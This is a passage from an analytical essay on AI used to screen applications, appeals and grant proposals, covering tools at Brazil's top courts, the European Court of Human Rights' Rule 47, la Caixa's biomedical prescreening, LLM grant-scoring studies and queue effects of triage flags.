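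Even the automatic part of the check involves judgement. To exempt people who are too ill to work, somebody has to decide which medical codes count. Gonshorowski criticised lists elsewhere that would exempt anyone with a code for a wrist splint or any kind of diabetes, and preferred to look for evidence of severity. His approach may be more sensible, but it settles a doubtful question for every member in advance, much as Hart's judge did when he decided which features make something a vehicle. The required proof can also exclude people. Federal rules let states take a person's word about illness during the first year, but at least six states want documents immediately, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). An applicant without insurance may be unable to afford the doctor who could supply those documents.

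States have gone further with AI in food benefits, where the incentives are worse. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that analyses cases and flags possible problems. The 2025 law will make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more cover between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, and the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. That rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households in the programme. Officials measure wrongful denials separately, and these don't increase a state's share of benefit costs. A state that sets its AI to flag more cases could therefore reduce its bill by catching overpayments, even if the extra requests for documents drive out households that qualify.

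## Screening of court filings and appeals

Courts also reject cases over paperwork, and a 2014 change at the European Court of Human Rights shows how much a completeness check can do without any AI. Until then, applicants could meet the filing deadline with a letter outlining the complaint and send the full form later. Under the current version of the stricter rule, the court's *Rule 47* (2024), the court doesn't examine an application that lacks required information, signatures or documents. The application normally counts as filed only on the day the applicant posts a complete version.

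### A stricter form in Strasbourg

Suppose a man loses his last national appeal on 1 March, which gives him until 1 July to apply. He posts his form on 20 June but forgets to attach a copy of the judgment. By the time the court's registry tells him, the deadline has passed and it is too late to send a corrected form. If he had made the same mistake in April, he could have sent a new form in time. Applicants have only the rest of the four months to correct a mistake, so a missing document that is easy to fix early on can end the case near the deadline. Food benefit recipients in San Francisco had a similar problem when their interviews fell near the end of the month.

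The court can still examine an incomplete application if the applicant explains the defect adequately or requests an urgent interim measure. It can also waive the requirements or choose a different filing date. But the European Court of Human Rights' *Institution of proceedings* (2003), a practice direction last amended in 2022, interprets "adequately" strictly. An applicant who couldn't get a document may have to prove it, for example with an authority's written refusal. She can't blame the rush to meet the deadline for a missing signature on the form that appoints her lawyer.

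Some of the requirements also take judgement to apply. The form alone must contain enough for the court to determine the "nature and scope" of the application, so an applicant can't write "see attached" and add a separate statement. A clerk who receives a very short account of the facts has to decide whether it is enough, which was roughly the dispute in the *Demirtaş* case.

In 2014, the first year of the stricter rule, the registry turned away about 12,000 applications for being incomplete, nearly a quarter of those it handled. The rule changed fewer final outcomes than that, because some applicants sent a corrected form in time and most of the others would have lost anyway. If the incomplete applications were about as strong as the rest, roughly 5% would have survived the admissibility stage at the court's 2020 rejection rate of 95%.

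The *Survey of practitioners’ experience of the operation of Rule 47*, by the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), asked lawyers whether they had trouble with the requirements for ink signatures on a single page or for filing by post. It also asked whether different parts of the registry handled the rule differently, which bears on premise 2 for human checkers. The survey is only a questionnaire, so it shows where the CCBE suspected problems, not how common they were.

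People without lawyers probably find the form hardest. An applicant doesn't need a lawyer at this stage, but she must explain in writing how she used the remedies in her own country and met the time limit, and provide supporting documents. No published study seems to compare how often applicants with and without lawyers fail the check.

### How an appeal reaches Brazil's top courts

Brazil's two top courts have been introducing AI to screen appeals since 2018. The Supreme Federal Court (STF) decides constitutional questions, and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) settles the interpretation of federal law. A person appealing to either court files the appeal with the court that ruled against her, and that court's president or vice-president checks whether it is admissible. If the appeal is rejected at this stage, she can file a second one, called an *agravo*, asking the higher court to admit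 the first.

These second appeals make up most of the STJ's caseload. The court received more than 508,000 cases in 2025, of which 316,153 were agravos against a refusal (Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta, 2026). It has 33 justices, so an equal split would give each more than 15,000 cases a year.

A unit attached to the STJ's presidency therefore screens most cases first. It stopped more than 250,000 between August 2024 and July 2026, or about 500 per working day, according to the *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), a report on the outgoing president's two years in office. A president who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than a minute for each, so staff must do nearly all of the reading. Premise 4, that a person decides the merits, did not describe this stage very well even before the court used AI.

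### What the Brazilian tools do

Victor, the STF's first AI tool, dates from 2018. It reads an appeal and suggests which "general repercussion" theme, if any, the appeal belongs to. The STF hears a constitutional question only if it matters beyond the parties, and it gives each such question a numbered theme. There are more than 1,400 themes (Miranda, 2025, *Admissibilidade do Recurso Extraordinário no Supremo Tribunal Federal*). If the STF has already settled the theme with a binding precedent, it can return the appeal to the lower court as inadmissible (Barroso and Mello, 2025, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*). The STF's president can dispose of such appeals before any other justice receives them.

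Theme matching bears more directly on the merits than filing does. Suppose the STF has ruled that a tax on software licences is valid, and a company appeals against a tax on software it customised for one client. If Victor puts the appeal under the existing theme and nobody objects, the company loses because of a ruling on a different question. The match fails the strength test because the theme determines the appeal's outcome as well as its classification.

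The STJ has built several tools for its own appeals. *Inteligência artificial no STJ* (Oliveira and Pimenta, 2023) describes the earliest, a 2018 pilot that extracted the provisions of federal law that each appellant said the lower court had violated. A later tool, Sócrates 2.0, also identifies the constitutional basis of the appeal and the conflicting rulings it cites. After a staff member confirms these details, the software lists the points on which the appeal may be inadmissible.

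The extraction is almost entirely a reading task, and staff can check it against the text in a minute or two. The list of possible defects is more influential. Staff who have just confirmed that the software read the appeal correctly may be inclined to trust this list too, even though deciding whether a point is inadmissible takes legal judgement, unlike copying out a list of provisions.

The STJ's most ambitious filter is *Admissibilidade Cotejada*, or "compared admissibility". It compares the lower court's refusal of an appeal with the agravo that challenges it, and predicts the grounds for the refusal and whether the agravo answers each of them. An agravo that leaves one ground unanswered normally fails. The project dates back to at least January 2023, though it is often dated to 2025, when an order by the STJ (2025) replaced the January 2023 order and named a new team. The STJ finished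 the last features in June 2026.

It can be hard to tell whether an agravo answers a ground. Suppose the lower court gave two grounds for refusing an appeal: it would require the STJ to re-examine the evidence, and the ruling already followed the STJ's case law. The appellant's lawyer spends ten pages on the case law and one sentence on the evidence, saying that both sides agree on the facts. If that is true, one sentence is a complete answer. A program that associates a proper rebuttal with several paragraphs of argument might still report the ground as unanswered, and a busy clerk might draft a refusal. The lawyer can't then file a better agravo, because the deadline has passed.

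STJ Logos, which the court launched in February 2025, is a generative system that can write as well as classify. Staff give it the case documents and an instruction, and it produces analyses, reports and draft decisions. By June 2026, staff had used its main features to help draft 261,117 decisions, roughly a quarter of the total if the court kept up its 2025 pace. These include rulings well beyond admissibility, so Logos isn't confined to procedural checks.

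| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor (STF) | An appeal | A suggested general repercussion theme | The court's president or another justice |
| Provision extraction (STJ) | An appeal | A list of the laws it says were violated | Nobody signs the list; a justice signs the later decision |
| Admissibilidade Cotejada (STJ) | A refusal and the agravo against it | The grounds of refusal, and whether the agravo answers them | Usually the court's president |
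| STJ Logos | Case documents and an instruction | Reports and draft decisions | The justice responsible for the case |

The STJ credits Logos with a large gain in productivity. Offices that used it for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. But in the meantime the court had brought in up to 350 temporary judges, who drafted more than 210,000 decisions and votes, and had hired 214 staff, mostly for the justices' offices. Logos may well have helped, but the comparison can't show how much. It also measures only the number of decisions, not whether they were right.

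Each office can write its own commands for Logos and share them, and since May 2026 the court has run a series of events to encourage this. Sharing spreads both good and bad commands quickly. If one office writes a command that treats a short argument as no argument, and ten others copy it, appellants before eleven justices will have the same problem.

The STF has been more cautious about drafting. Its generative tool, MarIA, writes reports and summaries and can also draft decisions. Luís Roberto Barroso, then the court's president, kept the decision-drafting feature switched off because he thought the idea was not yet mature enough and lacked a rigorous code of ethics. He and Mello expect AI drafting to become inevitable eventually. The STJ, meanwhile, was planning in November 2026 to train the justices themselves to use Logos, as Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal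 sobre uso de inteligência artificial*.

### Why high agreement proves little

Two Brazilian figures seem to show that errors at this stage are rare. Miranda, who advised on the STF's project to speed up admissibility decisions, writes that the court left the lower court's refusal standing in 99.4% of the agravos it analysed. That figure dates from about 2018, so it mostly describes people working without AI. The STJ reports that its panels upheld 98.47% of its screening unit's refusals up to March 2026.

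The first figure partly supports the defence, because if only six agravos in 1,000 succeed, a filter that wrongly stops a few at random will rarely change a final result. But it also makes high accuracy very easy to fake. A program that rejected every agravo unread would agree with the STF 99.4% of the time, yet it would find none of the successful ones, so its recall would be zero. A rate of 0.6% can also still cover many appeals. If the same share of the STJ's agravos deserved to succeed, that would be about 1,900 a year.

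The meaning of the STJ's 98.47% depends on whether it covers all of the unit's refusals or only those that parties challenged. The court says that very few parties challenge them. If the percentage covers all refusals, the panels overturned about 1.5% of the total, or nearly 4,000 out of 250,000. If parties challenged only one refusal in ten, for example, those 4,000 would be about 15% of the challenges. If the percentage covers only challenged refusals, the panels overturned very few of them, but nobody knows how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong.

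Panels can also uphold a wrong refusal on internal appeal. They belong to the same overloaded court as the screening unit and have their own reasons not to reopen cases. The STJ also doesn't separate refusals that staff prepared with AI from those prepared without it, so the figure can't show whether the software made the unit better or worse.

Neither court seems to have published how often staff follow the suggestions of Victor or Admissibilidade Cotejada, or how often the tools miss an argument that an experienced clerk would notice. No study seems to have measured how any of these tools changes the outcomes of appeals.

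AI may not be necessary for this screening, since the STF project Miranda worked on mainly used conventional software. Staff answered a set series of questions about each appeal, the system generated a standard draft from the answers, and other staff reviewed it. Miranda argues for simple systems like this rather than an early commitment to generative AI. Such systems don't necessarily have less influence than AI, though, because fixed questions and standard drafts can also push unusual appeals into the wrong category. Miranda cites critics who worry that Brazil's courts already pursue superficial standardisation and a "justice of numbers".

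Two courts check each appeal, which is a safeguard. The lower court's refusal doesn't bind the higher one, so an appellant can file an agravo and get a second opinion. But the second opinion is less useful if both courts use the same software. The STJ has planned to extend Athos, a tool that matches appeals to issues the court has already decided or is about to decide, to the 32 courts whose rulings it reviews. If Athos matches an appeal to the wrong issue in the lower court and makes the same mistake with the agravo, the second check may not catch the error.

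### How Resolution 615 grades the risks

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises 91 courts, regulates their use of AI through Resolution 615/2025. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) must follow the resolution, but the Supreme Federal Court (STF) is outside the council's control. Barroso and Mello say the STF applies similar standards.

The resolution bans some uses, such as predicting from sensitive personal data whether someone will commit a crime, and divides the rest into high and low risk. Evaluating evidence and concluding how a legal rule or precedent applies to particular facts are high-risk. Sorting and grouping cases, finding relevant precedents and drafting supporting text are low-risk if people supervise the work and the judge is responsible for the final version. Courts must monitor and audit each system in proportion to its risk.

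Extracting cited provisions is clearly low-risk under this scheme. Logos probably is too when it drafts text on a judge's instructions, even if the text disposes of the case. Admissibilidade Cotejada is harder to classify. Listing the grounds of a refusal is extraction, but finding that an agravo fails to answer them looks like a conclusion about how a rule applies. A court could reasonably call the tool low-risk because a person makes the final decision. That classification would rest on premise 4, which the European Commission refused to accept as sufficient in its draft guidelines on the EU AI Act.

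Cardoso (2026), a federal judge, argues in *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial na redação* that AI influences how judges build and justify decisions even if it never formally decides a case. Cardoso doubts that supervision will always be meaningful, because a judge can review a draft without working through the reasoning behind it, and her authorship is then only formal. Barroso and Mello write that a judge who simply accepts the machine's proposal saves time and looks more productive, an incentive that comes partly from the volume of cases.

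The resolution requires courts to log their use of AI automatically, but lets judges decide whether to mention it in a ruling. A lawyer whose agravo fails for not answering a ground may therefore never learn that software made the comparison, or know to look for the kind of mistake that software makes. The logs should allow the STJ to compare how often panels overturn refusals made with and without AI, which its published figures don't show. According to committee minutes (STJ, 2025), the court was still working on its own detailed rules in December 2025, ten months after launching Logos.

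Some parties probably have better access than others to a human who might correct a mistake. Parties generally need a lawyer to appeal to either court, though prisoners can file habeas corpus petitions themselves. Lawyers can ask to speak to the STJ's presidency about a case, and it held 3,740 such meetings between September 2024 and July 2026. About 2,350 of them concerned agravos, which is fewer than one meeting for every 100 cases the screening unit stopped. A public defender with hundreds of clients is unlikely to have as much time to request meetings as some other lawyers.

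### Selection in Colombia and correction in India

Colombia's Constitutional Court uses AI to find cases worth hearing, but not to reject any. Anyone in Colombia can file a complaint called a *tutela*, without a lawyer, asking almost any judge to protect a fundamental right. All the judgments go to the Constitutional Court, which receives hundreds of thousands a year and selects well under 1% for review. Its AI tool, PretorIA, which the court introduced in 2020, reads the judgments, tags those that meet criteria the court chose, and lets staff search and count them before judges make the selection.

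A person whose case PretorIA fails to flag keeps the lower courts' result, so she loses less than an applicant who fails Rule 47. The tool could still greatly influence which cases the judges notice. If a judgment about a refused cancer drug lacks the right tag, the judges can still formally select it, but nobody is likely to find it among several hundred thousand others.

PretorIA may disadvantage people without lawyers less than a filter that reads their own filings would. It works from the judge's text, so a badly written complaint does less damage, but the software will miss any important fact the judge left out. As with the Brazilian tools, there seems to be no study of how PretorIA has changed which cases the court selects, or of how often judges choose a case it didn't flag.

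The Indian Supreme Court's tool for finding defects in electronic filings has the least power over a case, because the lawyer can correct problems such as a missing document before the registry decides whether to accept the filing. If the tool reports a defect that isn't there, the lawyer wastes a few minutes, and if it misses one, the registry can still find it and ask for a correction. A tool like this would have helped the man in Strasbourg who forgot to attach the judgment, if he could have used it before posting his form.

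The 200 lawyers in the Indian pilot presumably know the filing rules better than most people and need the AI tool's help least. Litigants who represent themselves have to meet the same requirements without it. If the tool works well and only lawyers get it, the registry will return fewer of the lawyers' filings, and people without lawyers will account for a larger share of the remaining defects.

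## Pre-screening of grant applications

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona that funds research, has added AI to the eligibility stage of its main biomedical programme. The AI predicts how well reviewers would score the science, rather than checking for missing signatures or late submissions. A proposal with a poor predicted score can be eliminated before peer review. A British cybersecurity network went further in 2026 and used AI to reject half its applications before anyone had read them.

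### Why funders want a filter

Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and late 2025, according to *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that the growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, thinks generative AI probably explains a significant part of the increase, because applications began rising soon after ChatGPT appeared.

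The timing fits, but a tenfold difference between funders suggests that other things matter too. Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to*, and that period began well before ChatGPT. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win those that remain.

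Whatever causes the growth in applications, reviewers have to do the extra work. Suppose a funder receives 500 applications and gets three reviews of each. If applications grow by 57%, it needs 855 more reviews to make the same number of awards.

A filter is only one way to deal with this. UKRI has committed to much faster decisions by 2031 and in September 2026 announced eight changes to how it assesses grants. One is a test of triage by its own staff, who could reject weak proposals without sending them to reviewers. Staff who do this are also predicting merit, so the problem isn't unique to AI. UKRI also plans to use distributed peer review more, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. This method can keep up with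 demand without a filter, because every extra applicant is also a reviewer.

### A prediction of merit at the eligibility stage

The La Caixa Foundation's programme funds health research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €1 million. Before the foundation introduced AI screening, proposals went through an eligibility check and then remote peer review, in which experts scored them from 1 to 8. The best 80 or so then went to interview. The AI screens proposals between the eligibility check and peer review. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025), a conference paper by two of the foundation's staff, calls this step "content eligibility".

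Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how it works:

1. The foundation trains three language models on the full texts of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. These are small models specialised in biomedical text, which sort documents into classes and don't write anything.
2. Each model places a new proposal in one of three classes. In 2023 the bottom class meant a predicted score below 5.54 and the top class a score above 6.19.
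3. If all three models choose the bottom class, the system flags the proposal for removal. Otherwise it goes to peer review as usual.
4. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to peer review after all.

The word "eligibility" is misleading here, because these models have no conditions to apply. When the human reviewers asked which criteria the models used, the foundation told them there were none, only statistical similarities to earlier proposals. The prediction fails the strength test, because the models are meant to estimate the proposal's strength. Premise 2 of the defence, that rules fix the conditions, doesn't apply either, because there is no rule a careful clerk could have followed instead.

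This is far from a completeness check, as one of the foundation's own examples shows. To find out which parts of a proposal affected the prediction, the developers removed one section at a time and reran the model. One proposal got a better score without its section on ethical and social issues, though a completeness check would have stopped that version.

The models' prediction target is also fairly unstable. In 2023, only 0.65 points separated the bottom class from the top one. Reviewers' scores also don't determine which proposals win. In 2020, proposals that reached the interviews moved by an average of almost four places out of 12 between the remote reviews and the final ranking.

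Requiring all three models to agree makes the filter more cautious, though less than it might seem. In a trial on 546 proposals in 2022, all three models flagged 116, at least two flagged 160 and at least one flagged 216. On average, each model flagged 164, or 30% of the total. If the models had flagged proposals independently at that rate, all three would have agreed on only about 15. Some of the extra agreement must come from proposals that really were weak, but the models probably also share many of their mistakes, because they learned from the same scores and two of them are versions of the same model.

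Mistakes could also carry over from year to year. The foundation planned to retrain the models annually, using previously removed proposals as examples of weak ones even though no reviewer had scored them. If the system wrongly removes an unusual project and the two human reviewers miss the error, the next models will learn that similar projects are weak.

### What the hidden trial found

The 2022 trial is unusually informative because la Caixa ran the AI alongside the normal process and ignored its results. Every proposal got a full review, so the foundation could see how reviewers judged the ones the filter would have stopped, a comparison few institutions have made.

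The human reviewers rescued 30 of the 116 proposals that all three models had flagged, which left 86 for removal. None of the 30 reached the interviews, but one of the 86 won funding in the real competition. The remote reviewers had disagreed about that proposal, partly because they thought its impact might be too local.

The human reviewers also made a mistake in the trial. La Caixa had mixed 13 unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones it sent them, and they knew that some were unflagged but not which. Both reviewers would have discarded one of the 13, which also won funding. The AI-assisted process wouldn't have lost this project, since people only review the proposals that the models flag. But the mistake shows that two experienced people reading quickly can reject a proposal that goes on to win funding.

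Both projects were very different from what the programme normally funds. This is worrying because the human reviewers share the models' weakness. The models favour proposals that resemble past successes, and la Caixa chooses its reviewers partly because they know what usually succeeds. The foundation warned the reviewers that the models may flag a proposal for being too innovative, and told them it was their job to spot the value of such proposals. The reviewers asked for clearer guidelines on this.

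The later figures show that the human reviewers often disagree with the models. The 2025 figures come from a Nature article quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Rescued by a human reviewer | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Removed | 86 (not carried out) | 63 | 76 |
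| Share of applications removed | 16% | 13% | 11% |

People rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in 2023 and 2025, so they weren't just approving whatever the software suggested. These rescues also help the foundation legally. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that human oversight keeps the system within the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. After *SCHUFA*, that depends on how strongly people rely on the software's output. A 38% rescue rate is much better evidence of how much they rely on it than a signature on every rejection would be.

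Some reviewers still worried that knowing a proposal had been flagged would prejudice them against it. The foundation replied that reviewers had good reason to send doubtful proposals on to peer review, since losing a valuable project is far worse than doing an unnecessary review. It also argued that if the flag were hidden, people would have to do something close to a full review, which the screening was meant to avoid.

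As of 2024, applicants couldn't appeal if both reviewers agreed to remove their proposal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this their main concern. They note that the programme never offered appeals against ordinary eligibility decisions or peer review, but think the AI stage should allow them because the human check is superficial and people have an incentive to agree with the models.

### How many awards the filter costs

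In 2025 the foundation sent 638 proposals to peer review and funded 34 of them, or 5.3%. If the 76 removed proposals had been as good as the average reviewed one, about four of them would have been funded. Because the budget is fixed, they would have replaced about four of the proposals that were funded.

An estimate of four lost awards in 2025 is probably too high, because the models seem to pick out weaker proposals. In 2022, the filter would have removed 86 proposals, including one winner. At a success rate of about 5%, 86 average proposals would have included about four. Applying that one-to-four ratio to 2025 gives about one lost award out of 34. The 2023 results also suggest that the models pick out weaker proposals. Only one of the 35 rescued proposals reached the interviews, and it didn't win, although 35 average proposals would have included about two winners that year.

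These estimates are imprecise, because a single lost winner in 2022 is compatible with a true rate several times higher or close to zero. La Caixa can't repeat the comparison while the filter is in use, because nobody reviews the proposals it removes. But even the higher estimate supports part of the defence. The filter made 76 of the 680 rejections in 2025, and reviewers and interview panels made the other 604.

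It doesn't support everything the foundation has claimed. Ines Bouzon Arnaiz, who works on the programme, told Nature that the filter takes away "proposals that have no chance of being finally selected", which isn't true of the project that won in 2022. The average also doesn't show which applicants lose. If the filter mostly makes mistakes on unconventional projects, losing one award a year could matter little to the programme but a great deal to the few people who propose such projects.

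The benefit is modest too. Peer reviewers had 11% fewer proposals to read in 2025, but this required two quick readings of each of the 122 flagged ones. Many of the human reviewers in the trial doubted that this was worth the trouble and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation rejected the lottery because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and because it considers the interviews essential. It also hopes that larger programmes, where the same percentage would save more work, will adopt the system.

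### Keyword rules and a language model in India

A badly designed scope check can wrongly exclude far more proposals than la Caixa's prediction, even though a scope check looks more procedural. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic checks on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. The programme was for research on policy rather than technology, and a screening committee had already chosen 323 of the proposals for peer review.

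One check searched proposals for keywords that people had picked to match the programme's priorities. The other used a language model to judge whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes, and it automatically excluded any proposal containing certain phrases.

| | Keyword rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the committee, passed by the check | 255 | 148 |
| Chosen by the committee, stopped by the check | 68 | 175 |
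| Rejected by the committee, passed by the check | 115 | 96 |
| Rejected by the committee, stopped by the check | 521 | 540 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |

The language model would have stopped more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted reviewed. Its accuracy was 72%, only six points above the 66% that a program would have scored by rejecting everything. Similarly, a program could match Brazil's Supreme Federal Court by refusing every *agravo*.

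The language model's strictness explains a good deal of the gap, but probably not all of it. It passed 244 proposals, while the keyword rules passed 370. If the model had also passed 370, and the extra proposals had been as good as the ones it had already passed, its recall would have risen to about 69%, still ten points below that of the keyword rules.

The study is weak evidence about language models in general, because it doesn't name the model it used and tried only one way of instructing that model. The phrase exclusions may have caused many of the losses. For example, a proposal to study how India should regulate drones might contain a phrase that marks it as technology research, and the software would then exclude the proposal however good the model was. The study also doesn't mention testing the keyword lists on a separate set of proposals, so they might do worse on the next call.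 Current models are likely to do much better with good instructions.

Nagarajappa and colleagues treat the committee's choices as the correct answers, but the committee only decided which proposals peer reviewers should see. Many of the 323 presumably failed later, so the 175 losses are not equivalent to 175 lost grants. The committee may also have made mistakes, in which case some of the software's apparent errors were correct decisions.

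La Caixa's unanimity rule would have helped here. The two checks agreed on rejecting 495 proposals. If the programme had stopped only those, it would have spared the committee about half its reading and lost at most 68 of the proposals the committee chose, since the keyword rules alone rejected 68 of them.

### How well language models rank British proposals

The largest test of language models on recent grant proposals used 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical science. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score the applications and compared their scores with those of the original reviewers. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

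The best model was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. When the researchers averaged ten of its scores for each proposal, the correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.26. Using those scores to choose the better of two proposals would match the reviewers' choice between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Individual reviewers aren't much better than Gemma at predicting one another's scores. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same proposals averaged 0.24, compared with 0.19 between Gemma and a single reviewer. A funder that lets one member of staff reject proposals at the desk may therefore not be using a much better filter than Gemma. Gemma did much worse by comparison with members of the final panels, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with one another's and at only 0.14 with Gemma's. The panellists had read the same reviews before scoring,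 though, which probably made them agree more.

Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the model's scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel but might help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. Whether this is sensible depends heavily on how many proposals the funder rejects this way. Suppose the model's scores and the reviewers' averages both follow bell curves, with the correlation found in the study, and the funder wants to keep the 10% of proposals that reviewers rate highest. If it rejects the 15% that the model ranks lowest, it loses about 6% of that top tenth. If it rejects the lower half, it loses about 31%. Both results are better than rejecting the same number at random, but the second would be hard to defend to applicants.

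Such a funder would also have to use the model's ranking rather than its raw scores. All the models gave higher scores than the reviewers did, and all but one spread their scores much less. In one call, reviewers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.29 for Gemma's. A threshold that looks reasonable for reviewers' scores, such as 3.5, might screen out almost no applications when applied to the model's.

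Other systems could do considerably better. The researchers had only two sections of each application, and they had to use models that could run inside UKRI's secure computing environment, which ruled out the strongest ones. The much smaller test at Stanford Impact Labs was more encouraging, since AI did about as well as generalist reviewers at spotting the eventual winners. UKRI is paying for more work on the question. The project behind the British study also covers using AI as a third reviewer, as a summariser of other people's reviews, and as a set of specialists that each score one criterion, according to Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving*.

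### The CRANE rejections

In June 2026, CRANE, a UKRI-funded network of cybersecurity researchers, invited proposals for small pilot projects. It had about £580,000 to distribute, enough for 11 grants of the maximum size. The call document, CRANE (2026), said that the network might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and members of the award panel would decide the final ranking.

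In September, Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) that AI had rejected half the proposals before a human saw them. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to look again at every application, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

CRANE may have kept its promises as worded. The panel could still have ranked the surviving proposals, and the reviewers could still have answered for every review they wrote. But nobody wrote a review of the half that was screened out, so nobody was accountable for those rejections. Premise 4 is weakest here, because people decided the merits only of the proposals they saw.

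The network doesn't seem to have published the criteria the tool applied. The call did set some conditions that software could check fairly mechanically. An applicant had to be a full member of CRANE, could lead only one proposal and had to keep within a word limit. It would be surprising if half the applicants had broken rules like these. If the tool used the seven published assessment criteria, it was judging merit, since they include novelty, importance, deliverability and value for money. Only fit to the call resembles a procedural check, and even that requires a judgement about whether cybersecurity is central to the project.

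The label "AI triage" is misleading because CRANE's tool eliminated half the proposals rather than just delaying them. It also lacked la Caixa's two main safeguards, a low rejection rate and human review before rejection.

The reassessment could show how accurate the tool was. About half of the new awards should go to proposals the AI had turned down if its rejections were no better than random, and almost none if it was very accurate. CRANE had apparently not published the outcome by early December. Whatever the outcome, the delay has hurt applicants. The call required projects to start by December 2026 and finish by June 2027, so restarting the review in October left successful teams little time to hire anyone.

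The call's topics included avoiding automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and keeping meaningful human control over AI, so some of the rejected applicants may well have been experts on these problems.

### Proposals written with AI

If AI is partly responsible for the surge in applications, screening models increasingly have to assess text that another AI helped to write. No published study seems to have tested whether they favour such proposals. Thelwall and colleagues did not, and the applications they studied date from 2023, when fewer researchers wrote with AI. They warn, however, that applicants may start writing for the software instead of for experts.

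A funder could test this fairly easily by having a language model rewrite old proposals that were written without AI, without changing the science, and counting how many cross the filter's threshold. If many do, the filter is partly measuring who used a writing tool.

The effect on fairness could be positive or negative. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention the concern that algorithms that respond to readability may disadvantage researchers whose first language isn't English. AI could help those researchers write more fluently, a benefit that Newman-Griffis and colleagues also recognise. But anyone who can't or prefers not to use such tools would then stand out more.

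Applicants' use of AI to write proposals may also make filters less useful. RoRI expects it to raise the "quality floor" of applications while the ceiling stays the same. A model that learned to spot weak proposals from clumsy writing or a vague work plan will miss more of them once chatbots have fixed those flaws. A larger share of the proposals it still filters out might then be good ideas written up without a chatbot's help.

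La Caixa has planned to give the public access to its algorithm, along with a writing assistant for applicants. A biologist could then test her draft before the deadline and revise any section that scores badly, much as lawyers in India can check a filing for defects before the registry reviews it. But unlike a lawyer who completes a filing by adding a missing document, the biologist may pass the screening by rewriting her work plan without changing the project.

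## Triage: setting the order instead of rejecting

Unlike CRANE's tool, triage in the ordinary sense rejects nobody, so it formally produces no false rejections. This makes triage the easiest case for arguing that AI at an early stage has little influence.

Sorting can still change what happens to an applicant. She may have to wait longer, which can be as bad as a refusal if she needs a visa to see her dying father. Her file may go to a different official or get a closer review. The official may also see the software's label, such as "high risk", and read an ambiguous bank statement with that in mind.

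### What flags do to a queue

Suppose one official handles cases that arrive at random, nine an hour on average. Each takes her six minutes on average, with wide variation (the times follow an exponential distribution), so she could handle ten an hour if never idle. Because cases arrive unevenly, a queue builds up, and the average case waits 54 minutes before she opens it.

Now suppose software flags 10% of the cases, and she always takes a flagged case next when she finishes the one in hand. She is busy 90% of the time, and the case in hand needs another six minutes on average, so a new arrival waits an average of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 minutes for that case to finish. A flagged case also waits for any flagged cases ahead of it. Flagged cases take up 9% of her time, which raises their average wait to 5.4 ÷ (1 − 0.09), or about 5.9 minutes. An unflagged case waits for everything ahead of it and for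 flagged cases that arrive later and overtake it. Its average wait is 5.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 59 minutes.

| Average wait in minutes | Flagged cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served in order of arrival | – | 54 | 54 |
| 10% flagged | 6 | 59 | 54 |
| 50% flagged | 10 | 98 | 54 |

The average wait doesn't change, because the official does the same work in a different order. As with a filter in front of a fixed budget, some people lose what others gain. The exception is when the flagged cases are quicker to handle, because putting short jobs first can reduce the average wait (*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, 2023). Flagging 10% is worthwhile if the software picks the right cases, since each flagged case waits 48 minutes less and each of the others waits about five minutes more.

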